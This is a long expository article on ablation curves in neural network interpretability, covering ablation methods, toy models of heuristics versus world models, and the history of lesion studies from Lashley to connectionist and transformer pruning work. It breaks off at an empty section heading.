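# Ablation curves and the additivity of component contributions in trained networks

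## What is an ablation curve, and what does it measure?

An ablation curve is a graph of how well a trained neural network performs as researchers disable more and more of its parts. The horizontal axis shows the number or share of parts removed, and the vertical axis shows a measure of performance, such as the percentage of questions the network answers correctly. Researchers use these curves in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The approach resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from the abilities an animal loses when that region is damaged.

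One proposal is that the shape of an ablation curve indicates what kind of mechanism a network contains. A network that relies on many small, separate rules should get worse gradually as parts are removed, while one that relies on a single internal model of its subject should fail abruptly once the part carrying that model is gone. Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so an account of the curve has to start with how a transformer produces an answer.

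### From a prompt to an answer

A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers or symbols) and returns a score for every token that could come next. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 − 68 =" as its running example. The prompt has four tokens, and the correct next token is 158.

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then processes. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions in the text, for instance from "226" to the equals sign, where the answer has to appear. An MLP works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, which is high when the input fits a certain pattern. The neuron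 multiplies its own fixed vector by this activation and adds the result to the MLP's output.

Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vectors they read. Each one reads the current vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. In a network with n layers, the vector at the last position ends up as

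final vector = embedding + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

where the embedding is the vector the token started with, a₁ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer 1, m₁ is the output of that layer's MLP, and so on up the stack.

The network turns this vector into an answer by rescaling it to a standard size (normalisation) and then multiplying it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called its logit. A final function converts the logits into probabilities without changing their ranking, so the network answers correctly if 158 has the highest logit. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a rival answer such as 168.

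*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" to mean anything that adds its output to the residual stream, from a single neuron to a whole attention layer.

### Direct effect and total effect

Because the final vector is a sum, one can measure how much each term contributes to the logit of the correct token. Rushing and Nanda calculate a component's direct effect by multiplying its output vector by the matrix row for the correct token, after accounting for normalisation. If the normalisation factor is held fixed, the direct effects of all components, including the embedding, add up to the correct token's logit, apart from a constant.

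Ablation measures how the final logit changes when a researcher replaces a component's output and lets the rest of the network run as usual. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use terms from causal inference to distinguish two effects of the replacement. The total effect is the change in the output when every later component can respond to the replacement. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the intact run.

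A component's direct and total effects can differ a great deal, because later components use its output. A head that copies "226" to the last position may add nothing to the logit of 158, yet the later neurons that compute the answer depend on what it copied. Its direct effect is then close to zero, but its total effect is large. McGrath and colleagues saw this pattern when they ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. For the very last layers, only the direct effect mattered, since few components come after them. Position in the text also matters. A component that writes at the position of "226" cannot affect the next token directly, because its output reaches the last position only through later attention heads.

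Removing a component can also change the output by less than the component directly contributes. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token but whose removal lowers that logit by only 0.2. Changes in later parts of the network make up the remaining 0.3, an effect known as self-repair. The normalisation step also contributes, because removing one vector from the sum changes the sum's size and so changes the rescaling of everything left in it.

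An ablation curve plots a network's performance as researchers remove components. It measures the total effect of each removal, including any failures or compensation it causes in the remaining components.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a component requires some value to put in place of its output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from what it should mean for a network to run "without" a component, and conclude that the replacement should carry no information about the current input. Three common methods meet that condition. If A(x) is the component's output on input x, then

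- zero ablation replaces A(x) with a vector of zeros;
- mean ablation replaces A(x) with the average of A over a set of inputs;
- resample ablation replaces A(x) with A(x′), the component's output on another input x′ drawn at random.

A component's output can be split into its average and a part specific to the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out, while mean ablation removes only the input-specific part. If a head adds nearly the same vector for every prompt, mean ablation of that head will hardly change anything. Zero ablation may still harm performance substantially, even though the head carries almost no information about the prompt, because later layers developed during training with that constant vector always present.

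Resample ablation raises a different difficulty, because the replacement output comes from another input. If the network runs on "226 − 68 =" while one head delivers the output it gave for "21 + 17 =", the later layers receive a familiar kind of output from the wrong problem, and they may compute partly with 21. Li and Janson write that a replacement can hurt performance through deletion (losing the original information) and spoofing (inserting misleading information), among other ways. Individual replacements also give noisy results, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for their ablations. The same component can look more or less important depending on the ablation method. All three methods leave the network's weights unchanged and involve no retraining.

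### Drawing the curve

To draw a curve, a researcher must first choose the unit of removal, which determines how many components there are to remove. The five language models examined in Li and Subramani (2026), *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, contain between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts individual MLP neurons.

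An ablation curve also depends on the order in which components are removed. With a random order, the curve shows how much performance drops when arbitrary components are removed. With a ranked order, the researcher scores every component for importance and removes either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones first. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), a study of neurons in translation and language models, did both, zeroing growing percentages of neurons from the top of the list and then from the bottom. If the ranking is good, performance should drop much sooner when neurons are removed from the top.

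Comparison with random removal can reveal that a ranking is wrong. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) scored the neurons of small image classifiers by how much each neuron's output revealed about the correct class. Within a single layer of networks built from ReLUs, a common type of neuron, the score was a reasonable guide to importance. But when they ranked all the neurons of a handwritten-digit classifier together, removing the lowest-scoring neurons first did more harm than removing neurons at random. Scores differed from layer to layer, so the network-wide ranking reflected a neuron's depth as well as its importance.

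The researcher then removes components cumulatively, keeping earlier ones out as more are removed, and measures performance on the same test questions at each step. *AL2* (2020), a paper on a training method for classifiers, zeroes the activations of one layer in steps of 10 per cent, from none to all, and summarizes the result as the area under the curve. Cumulative removal is useful because, as Amjad and colleagues note, networks usually have far more neurons than they need, so removing one often changes almost nothing.

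The procedure needs repeating with other random orders and, where possible, other networks. For each digit-recognition setting, Amjad and colleagues averaged the results from 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Few research groups can do that with a large language model, and published curves for such models often come from one network.

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs, on two tasks involving medical terms. One task was to pick the right definition of a term from five options, and the other was to decide whether a word was jargon. They ranked the 1,056 components by how accurately each one's direct contribution, taken alone, would answer the questions. Then they zeroed the top components cumulatively and compared the effect with that of removing randomly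 chosen components from outside the top 20.

On the definitions task, the general-purpose version of the model started at 76.1 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy had fallen to chance, which is 20 per cent with five options, by the time 20 top-ranked components had been removed, while random removal lowered accuracy more gradually. On the yes-or-no task, both removal orders produced similar, shallow declines. Keng and Sun conclude that the definitions task relies on a small set of specialised components and the yes-or-no task on contributions from many. This is plausible for the definitions task. On the yes-or-no task, however, the model started at 58.8 per cent, less than nine points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so a shallow decline was nearly guaranteed.

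Each point on an ablation curve shows the total effect of removing a set of components. The drop between two neighbouring points is the effect of removing the next component after the earlier ones are gone, which may differ from the effect of removing it from an intact network. If the same components are removed in two different orders, the two curves therefore start and end at the same values but can differ greatly in between. Removing any set of components is also expected to reduce performance somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare each set they ablate with a random set that has the same number of heads and the same number of MLPs.

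### Bags of heuristics and world models

One of the two kinds of mechanism that the curve is supposed to tell apart is a bag of heuristics, which is made of many narrow rules that each add a little to the score, or logit, of some answers. Nikankin and colleagues introduced the phrase for arithmetic in language models. They describe a neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B that activates strongly on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =" it favours 172 as well as the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the two numbers and raise other groups of answers. On their account, 158 gets the highest logit because many of these small increases add up there, and no single neuron computes the subtraction.

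A world model here is an internal representation of the state of the thing being predicted, which later computations use. The standard example comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. The network received only the moves, not the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal vectors as input, to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes recovered the position with high accuracy. When the researchers altered the internal vectors so that a probe predicted a different disc on one square, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The network was therefore using a stored representation of the board position.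 *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that the network encodes each square relative to the player whose turn it is, as mine, yours or empty. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report board representations in seven more language models trained on the game.

A network can have both kinds of mechanism at once, because narrow rules can compute a shared representation. Whether an Othello square is occupied depends only on whether someone has already played there (the four central squares are full from the start). Sixty small rules, one for each remaining square, would be enough to represent which squares are occupied, and every later component could then read the result. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that could play a similar part in arithmetic. These neurons, which they call indirect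 heuristics, respond to just one of the two numbers in the problem and often write a feature for later layers to use rather than a particular answer. Narrow rules can also read a stored board to pick out legal moves. *Emergent Linear Representations* reports hints that the Othello network has more than one circuit for doing so towards the end of a game.

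## Why should separate heuristics fail gradually and a shared model fail all at once?

Accuracy alone cannot show which of the two mechanisms a network uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table. The program would never make a mistake, but they think it unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Telling the two mechanisms apart requires evidence from inside the network, such as ablation results.

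The prediction is about how the logit difference changes as a researcher removes components one at a time. With a bag of heuristics, each removal should lower the logit difference a little, and removing several components together should lower it by the sum of their individual effects. With a world model that one component writes and many others read, most removals should still have only a small effect, but removing the writer should eliminate nearly all of the remaining logit difference, however many other components are left.

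### Two toy networks

The prediction follows from simple arithmetic on two imaginary networks. Network A has twenty components, and each adds 0.5 to the logit difference, so the intact network favours the correct answer by 10. If S is the set of components that survive ablation, the logit difference is

D_A(S) = Σ 0.5, summed over the components in S.

Network B has the same twenty components, which add the same amounts, but only if they can read a shared variable. One further component, w, writes that variable and adds nothing to the logit difference itself. With the twenty components as the readers, the logit difference is

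D_B(S) = g(S) × Σ 0.5, summed over the readers in S,

where the gate g(S) is 1 if w is in S and 0 if it is not.

Both intact networks have a logit difference of 10. In network A, each removal lowers it by 0.5, so after k removals it is 10 − 0.5k, regardless of order. In network B, removing a reader lowers it by 0.5 as long as w is in place. Removing w lowers it to 0, which is a drop of 10 if w is removed first and 5 if ten readers have already been removed.

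| Components removed | A, any order | B, readers first | B, w first | B, w eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 11 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks also differ in whether their losses add up. In A, the losses from removing each of the twenty components alone sum to 10, which equals the loss from removing all twenty together. In B, the losses from removing each reader alone sum to 10, and removing w alone causes another loss of 10. The total of 20 is twice the maximum possible loss because it counts each reader's contribution once when the reader is removed and again when w is removed. Removing w and one reader together causes a loss of 10, although their separate losses sum to 10.5.

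*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names these ways of combining components. In an ADDER gate, several components each contribute to a receiving component's output, and losing one weakens that output. In an AND gate, the receiving component affects the result only if all its inputs are present. Network A is a single ADDER gate. In network B, each reader depends on w as in an AND gate, and an ADDER gate then sums the readers.

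### Removing only the readers

As long as w is intact, the gate equals 1 and the formula for B becomes the formula for A. A researcher who removes only readers will therefore get the same straight line and the same additive losses from both networks, and more precise measurement would not distinguish them.

This could easily happen in practice. A study may ablate only late-layer neurons when the shared variable comes from an attention head in an early layer. The choice of ranking can also hide w's effect. Since w makes no direct contribution in network B, a ranking by direct contribution, like Keng and Sun's, would put it at or near the bottom, and the curve would look like A's until almost every component had been removed. If the researcher instead ranked components by the loss from removing each one alone, w would come first and the curve would drop to zero in one step.

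Random removal can easily miss w. If we remove ten of network B's 21 components at random, w remains with probability 11/21, or just over half. If w were a single neuron among 300,000, removing a random 1 per cent of the neurons would miss it 99 times in 100.

A Sudoku experiment shows what removing a reader can look like in a trained network. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes neurons in the final layer that commit the network to placing a digit in one particular cell, once only one digit can go there. The researchers collected 1,000 puzzle states in which two cells were ready to fill, and mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The logit of that cell's correct digit fell by 11.4 on average, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. Because the ablated neurons are in the last layer, removing them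 could not disturb what the earlier layers had worked out about the puzzle. This result alone would fit a network made of separate rules equally well.

### What the derivation assumes

Network B fails abruptly because a single component writes the shared variable. The definition of a world model does not require this. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it in terms of a computation that goes from the input to an internal vector and then to the output, where some simple function can read a simplified state of the world from the vector. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that turns camera images into a position on a floor plan and turns that position into motor commands. If every route from camera to motors passes through the floor plan, erasing the plan leaves the motors with no information about the room. But the plan could come from one component or from hundreds.

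Suppose ten components each write a tenth of the shared variable and the readers respond in proportion. With n writers and r readers left, the logit difference is (n/10) × 0.5 × r. Removing the writers one by one now lowers it by 1 each time, so the curve is a straight line from 10 to 0, steeper than network A's but just as smooth. The losses are still not quite additive, since removing one writer and one reader together lowers the logit difference by 1.45, while their separate effects sum to 1.5. A world model may also consist of separable parts. If a different component wrote the state of each square of an Othello board, losing one would harm only the moves that depend on that square, and the model would fail piece by piece.

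By assumption, the heuristics in network A do not depend on one another or on anything else that ablation might remove, but real heuristics need input. Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads in Llama3-8B copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the heuristic neurons act. Ablating those heads would cut off the input to all the heuristics at once. The curve would then drop sharply, like network B's, although the network would have lost a copy of the question and not a model of subtraction. Indirect heuristics create a milder dependence, because later neurons use their output.

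Neither formula accounts for components that compensate for lost ones. Chen and colleagues describe a third arrangement, the OR gate, in which the receiving component keeps working as long as at least one input survives. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked paths for different functions that were all necessary. If network B had a second component that wrote the same variable as w, removing either one alone would do no harm, and performance would collapse only after both were removed. In network A, spare components that took over from lost ones would make the curve flat at first.

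The shape of the curve also depends on the performance measure. Network A's curve is straight when performance is measured by the logit difference D, because the contributions add up in D, but they do not add up in probability. If only the correct answer and one rival are in play, the probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−D). For network A this is still 99.3 per cent after ten removals and 92 per cent after fifteen, but 62 per cent after nineteen and 50 per cent after twenty. If this one prompt is scored only as right or wrong, network A gives the correct answer through nineteen removals and loses it at the twentieth, so even a perfectly additive network can produce a cliff.

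Finally, the ablation has to reach w and erase the shared variable. In the formula, the readers contribute nothing once w is removed, but in a real network they still receive some input, and their output depends on what replaces w. After resample ablation, for example, they might promote a wrong answer as strongly as they had promoted the right one.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reports that a trained network kept answering after parts of its weights were deleted, but could no longer tell apart two prompt formats, A and B, that called for different readings. In one case, deleting a single attention head left 96 per cent of the format B answers intact, but the network also applied the format B reading to 93 per cent of format A prompts. Deleting the same head together with the MLP in its layer had the opposite effect, and nearly all prompts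 got the format A reading. In either case, the network kept only one of its two ways of answering, so accuracy averaged over both formats would fall to about half.

### Who has made the prediction

The claim that separate heuristics fail gradually is better documented than the claim that a shared model fails all at once. Nikankin and colleagues found that knocking out one type of heuristic lowered accuracy only partway. They explain this in part by the other types still supporting the answer, since they think heuristics contribute small boosts that add up. They contrast this with a single, cohesive algorithm but do not say how such an algorithm would behave under ablation.

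They also cite concurrent work on the Othello network, which attributes the network's choice of legal moves to many heuristics. On that account, many independent rules, each covering a small area, also compute the board state. Because these rules produce a board state rather than the answer itself, whether the network fails gradually depends on how many rules support each square and on how later components use the board state.

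Writers on AI safety forums have extended the idea to neural networks in general, proposing that all their computation consists of simple, local rules learned from the training data. Proponents concede the objection that any computation breaks down into simple rules if one allows enough of them. The general hypothesis also does not imply gradual failure, because it allows rules in one layer to use the outputs of rules in earlier layers, and a rule that many later rules use is a bottleneck like w. Predicting gradual failure requires the narrower claim that the rules contribute to the answer in parallel.

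The closest precedent for both kinds of failure together comes from image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) compared two designs in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. In VGG, the older design, each layer passes its output only to the next layer. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to a running sum, as the layers of a transformer do. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its performance to chance. Deleting a single block from a 110-layer residual network usually made no noticeable difference, and deleting more blocks raised the error rate smoothly.

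Veit and colleagues explain that information in a residual network can pass through each block or go around it, so a network with 54 blocks contains 2^54 paths from input to output. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2^44 of them, or one in 1,024, yet the error rate was only about 0.2. They compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer and whose performance depends smoothly on the number of members. VGG has a single path, so any deletion breaks it.

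This comparison, however, is about wiring rather than what a network represents. Deleting a layer from VGG cuts off all the information the later layers need, whether or not the network has a world model. Transformers have residual connections, which is some reason to expect a gradual decline when researchers delete their layers, whatever the mechanism inside. The whole prediction appears in none of these works. It combines Nikankin and colleagues' account of heuristics with the general logic of a bottleneck.

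A bag of heuristics might perform well after losing some of its components and still perform badly in a situation that none of its rules fits. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. When researchers blocked 1 per cent of the streets at random, its performance collapsed, and the article argues that a network with a consistent street map could have found a way around. This makes the heuristics fragile and the world model robust, the opposite of what is expected under ablation, but the researchers had changed the streets and left the network whole.

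## How did damage curves come to be read as evidence about representation?

Long before transformers, psychologists were inferring how a system stores knowledge from how damage affects its performance. In the 1920s Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, destroyed part of each rat's cerebral cortex and tested them again. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929) he reported that their performance fell roughly in proportion to the amount of cortex destroyed, and that for mazes the location of the damage mattered little. He called this mass action. He also held that within large regions of cortex any part could do the work of any other, which he called equipotentiality.

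If a memory were stored in one place, a lesion should either miss it or erase it. Lashley saw a gradual loss and concluded that the memory had no single location. In 1950 he wrote that "there are no special cells reserved for special memories".

The psychologist Walter Hunter had already objected in 1930 that a maze offers a rat many cues, including sights, smells and the feel of the walls. If each sense depends on its own patch of cortex, a larger lesion deprives the rat of more cues, and performance declines steadily even though every patch is specialised. Lashley's curve fitted both explanations, so he needed a different kind of experiment to answer Hunter. He blinded rats before they learned the maze and, after they had learned it, removed the visual area of the cortex. The rats still lost much of what they had learned, which suggested that the area did more than process sight.

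### Graceful degradation in 1986

Lashley's idea returned in the 1980s with connectionism, which modelled the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Its main text was the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In the opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton credit Lashley with insisting on distributed representation, though they think he overstated equipotentiality.

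"The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing" first uses the phrase "graceful degradation" to mean tolerance of bad input, not tolerance of damage. Its example is a small network that stores facts about 27 members of two gangs, with one unit for each person. If someone looks up a person by a list of features and one feature is wrong, the network still usually retrieves the best match. This network uses a local representation, in which one unit stands for one item.

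They introduce damage in their next example, a pattern associator. Four units encode the sight of a rose and four others its smell. Each unit takes the value 1 or −1, and each connection between the groups has a weight of 0.25 or −0.25. The signs are chosen so that all four contributions to a smell unit push it in the right direction and together bring it to 1 or −1. Removing one sight unit leaves every smell unit with the right sign but a strength of 0.75, and removing another lowers the strength to 0.5. Each removal lowers the strength by the same amount, whatever the order, as in the imaginary network A.

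The network tolerates damage less well once the same weights hold a second memory. Suppose the rose's pattern on the sight units is 1, −1, −1, 1 and the weights also link a steak, with the pattern −1, 1, −1, 1, to its own smell. The intact network keeps the two apart because the steak's share of the weights cancels out when the rose appears. But if we remove the first two sight units, the rose's share and the steak's share each contribute at half strength, so any smell unit that should be 1 for one object and −1 for the other gets a total of zero. If we remove the first and third units instead, every smell unit keeps the right sign for the rose. So how gracefully the network degrades depends on how much it has stored as well as on how it stores it.

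*Distributed Representations*, a later chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, gives the general argument. It defines a distributed representation as one in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many items. The network stores a new item by changing a very large number of weights very slightly. These changes add up for the intended pattern and mostly cancel for unrelated ones. No single weight is essential to any memory, so losing a few weights weakens many memories slightly.

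Hinton and colleagues thought the brain would still need different modules for different kinds of information, with distributed codes inside each one, an arrangement they describe as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Their argument therefore predicts gradual loss when damage removes part of a module, but gives no reason to expect gradual loss when damage removes the whole module.

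### Lesioned reading networks

Connectionists could test these ideas by damaging networks and comparing the results with patients' behavior. Their best-known case was deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. A patient may read RIVER as "ocean", an error of meaning. Nearly all patients also make visual errors, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals". Earlier accounts had to assume several separate injuries to explain why the two kinds of error occur together.

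*Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) traces the connectionist account to a network that Hinton and Sejnowski built in 1986. It linked the spellings of 20 short words to their meanings through 20 intermediate units. When they removed one intermediate unit at a time, only 1.4 per cent of the network's responses were wrong. But 59 per cent of those errors were the exact meaning of another word, which tended to resemble the correct word in spelling, meaning or both.

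Hinton and Shallice (1991) then built a larger version for 40 words of three or four letters. Letter units fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 meaning units for features such as "has legs" or "found on farms". The meaning units also exchanged signals with 60 "clean-up" units, so the network could adjust its initial output over several steps. They trained the network until it produced the right meaning for every word. They then removed random units or connections, or added random noise to the weights, at many levels of severity.

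The damaged network's output counted as a response only if it was close to the meaning of some word and clearly closer to that word than to any other. Otherwise it was an omission. For the input CAT, "dog" was an error of meaning, "cot" a visual error and "rat" a mixed one. Lesions at almost every location produced all three types more often than random guessing would. Damage near the letters led to relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meanings led to relatively more errors of meaning.

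Their explanation relies on attractors, stable patterns towards which the network's activity moves. Each word's meaning is an attractor, and any starting pattern close enough to it ends up there. CAT and COT look alike, so they produce similar starting patterns, and training has to shape the regions around the two meanings so that each word's starting pattern falls in the right one. Damage shifts the boundaries of these regions, so a starting pattern that used to lead to "cat" may lead to "cot", even when the damage is entirely among the units that deal with meaning. One lesion can therefore cause both kinds of error.

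When Hinton and Shallice removed every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network answered only 40 per cent of trials correctly. Yet in 91.7 per cent of the omissions, its output was still closest to the right one of the five word categories, against 20 per cent expected by chance. Much of the information had survived in outputs that the scoring rule counted as failures. After another lesion, the network kept 75 per cent of its food words but no more than 34 per cent of any other category. A second network that differed only in its random starting weights did not show this pattern, which might otherwise look like evidence for a food module.

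Plaut and Shallice then varied the wiring and the training method, and added a second network that turned meanings into pronunciations. The mixture of errors persisted as long as attractors operated somewhere after the damaged point. They also trained a network on concrete and abstract words, giving the concrete words more features of meaning. Damage to the direct route from spelling to meaning hurt abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up route hurt concrete words more. The network used both routes for all the words, but it relied more on the clean-up units for concrete words because those words had more features for the units to work with.

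### Dissociations that vanish in larger networks

Psychologists who study brain-damaged patients call opposite deficits of this kind a double dissociation. One patient can do task 1 but not task 2, and another can do task 2 but not task 1. Psychologists traditionally took this pattern as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each task. Connectionist networks let researchers test that inference by building a network without modules, damaging it, and seeing whether the same pattern ever appeared.

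It did in the networks that Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained. A typical one had eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. Its task was to copy eight binary digits, except that when the first four were all ones or all zeros it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible inputs, 224 followed the main rule and 32 the exception. Different forms of damage had these effects:

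| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Another hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One input connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another input connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| All weights scaled down | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The fourth row is the reverse of the third, so together they show a double dissociation in a network without modules. But Bullinaria and Chater doubted that it would persist in larger networks. Theirs had sixteen hidden units, twice the minimum for the task, yet removing a single unit or connection could still ruin performance on one kind of input. Tim Shallice had dismissed earlier demonstrations on the same grounds, and by his standard such a network was not properly distributed.

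Their 1995 article confirmed the doubt. As they increased the number of hidden units, the double dissociations turned into single ones, with the exceptions always failing before the regular items. *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, a 2005 review by Bullinaria, explains why by comparing each hidden unit's contribution to an output unit with the sum of all contributions. Removing a hidden unit hardly changes the output if this ratio is well below one, but can reverse it if the ratio is above one. Very few ratios exceeded one in a network with 100 hidden units, but many did in a network with 30 trained on the same task, and damage made the smaller network's performance fluctuate wildly. He estimates that avoiding such effects takes tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

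The two networks had learned the same task from the same examples, so the difference between one's smooth curve and the other's jagged curve is better evidence of how many spare units each had than of what kind of solution each had found.

The single dissociation that remained comes from the order in which a network learns items. Bullinaria notes in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems* that the items learned first end up furthest from the threshold between a right and a wrong output, so they are the last to fail. A network usually learns regular items first because their weight changes reinforce one another, but frequent repetition also makes it learn items early. Virginia Marchman reported in 1993 that irregular past tenses outlasted regular ones in a damaged network. Bullinaria attributes this to her training set, which presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones.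 He reproduced the reversal by making irregular items 20 times as frequent as regular ones.

None of this shows that large networks lack modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which 100 handle only long multiplication, 100 handle only long division and the remaining 200 serve both. A small random lesion might fall mostly on one module, but a large one would almost certainly hit both. The network would then lose multiplication and division together, and the modules would not show up in the results.

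### The method of damage

Until 2020 most connectionists assumed that it made little difference how they damaged a network. Plaut and Shallice had obtained similar deficits from removing units, cutting connections and adding noise, and Bullinaria and Chater had reached the same conclusion. Guest, Caso and Cooper tested the assumption in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (2020), using a model of how people store knowledge about objects. In the model, units for names, visual features and verbal descriptions all connect to one central group of units, the hub.

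Lambon Ralph and colleagues had used this model to explain a difference between two brain diseases. Patients with semantic dementia tend to lose knowledge of all kinds of objects, while patients with a form of encephalitis often lose more knowledge of living things than of other objects. In the simulations, cutting connections produced the general loss and adding noise to the weights produced the selective one. They concluded that the diseases damage the same system in different ways.

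Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of two sets of 48 objects. In both sets, animals resembled one another more than man-made objects did, as the theory required. The researchers damaged every network ten times at each level of severity, plotted naming accuracy for animals and for man-made objects, and measured the area between the two curves. They reproduced the earlier result with the first set. With the second set, cutting connections harmed the naming of man-made objects more than that of animals, a deficit not seen in either disease. Noise still harmed the naming of animals more, but the gap was much smaller than with the first set.

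The sets differed in the number of features per animal, which nobody had treated as important. It was about 42 in the first set and about 36 in the second. When Guest and colleagues raised the number in a variant of the second set, they got the first set's results. The apparent signature of a disease depended on a combination of the damage method and the training data.

The method of damage does not always matter. In a model of routine sequences of actions, they found that every method except scaling down all the weights had equivalent effects. They advise modellers to check in each case whether the method matters.

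### Deep networks

In the 2010s, machine learning researchers took up the same experiments to understand the networks themselves. In an early example, Veit and colleagues deleted layers from residual and VGG networks.

In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2017) explained the resilience of residual networks by proposing that the blocks within one stage all refine the same estimate, so deleting a block leaves the estimate a little rougher but still usable. In this account the blocks update a shared representation, whereas Veit and colleagues attributed the resilience to many separate paths that act somewhat like independent voters. Both accounts predict that errors rise smoothly as blocks are deleted.

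In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained some image classifiers on correct labels and others on partly or wholly randomised labels. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. The researchers then set increasing numbers of randomly chosen units to zero and measured accuracy on the training images. The memorising networks lost accuracy after fewer removals. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct labels, those that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than those that did worst.

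A network that has memorised random labels has no general rule, so it is the closest thing in these experiments to a collection of separate facts. It was nevertheless the brittle one, while the generalising network declined gradually, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of the present-day prediction implies. This is not a direct test, because memorised labels, unlike heuristics of the kind found in arithmetic, do not work on new problems. Memorising may also use up most of a network's capacity and leave few spare units, which would fit Bullinaria's explanation. Still, the experiment is good evidence against treating a gradual decline as a sign that a network has merely memorised its answers.

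Morcos and colleagues also found that units that responded mainly to one class of image were no more important than others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) qualified this by showing that removing one unit could severely reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from two transformers, a translation model and Google's language model BERT, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* After ranking the heads by estimated importance, they could remove about 20 per cent of them from the translation model and 40 per cent from BERT with no noticeable loss in performance.

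The translation model tolerated some removals better than others. Michel and colleagues found that it still produced reasonable translations with only a fifth of the heads that relate words within the source sentence, or within the translation so far. But quality collapsed when they removed more than about 60 per cent of the heads that carry information from the source sentence to the translation. Those heads are the only route between the two sentences, so the sharp drop reveals a bottleneck in the model's design. That bottleneck would exist whether the model translated by rules of thumb or by something more unified.

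Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, interpreted the spare heads differently. They found that a few specialised heads contributed most to the performance of a translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and they pruned 38 of its 48 heads with little loss of quality. They kept training the model as they pruned it, so their result shows how few heads a model needs after adjusting, whereas Michel and colleagues tested how many it can lose without adjusting. Later work on self-repair gave another reason to be cautious about heads that look unnecessary.

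### The same curve, read the other way

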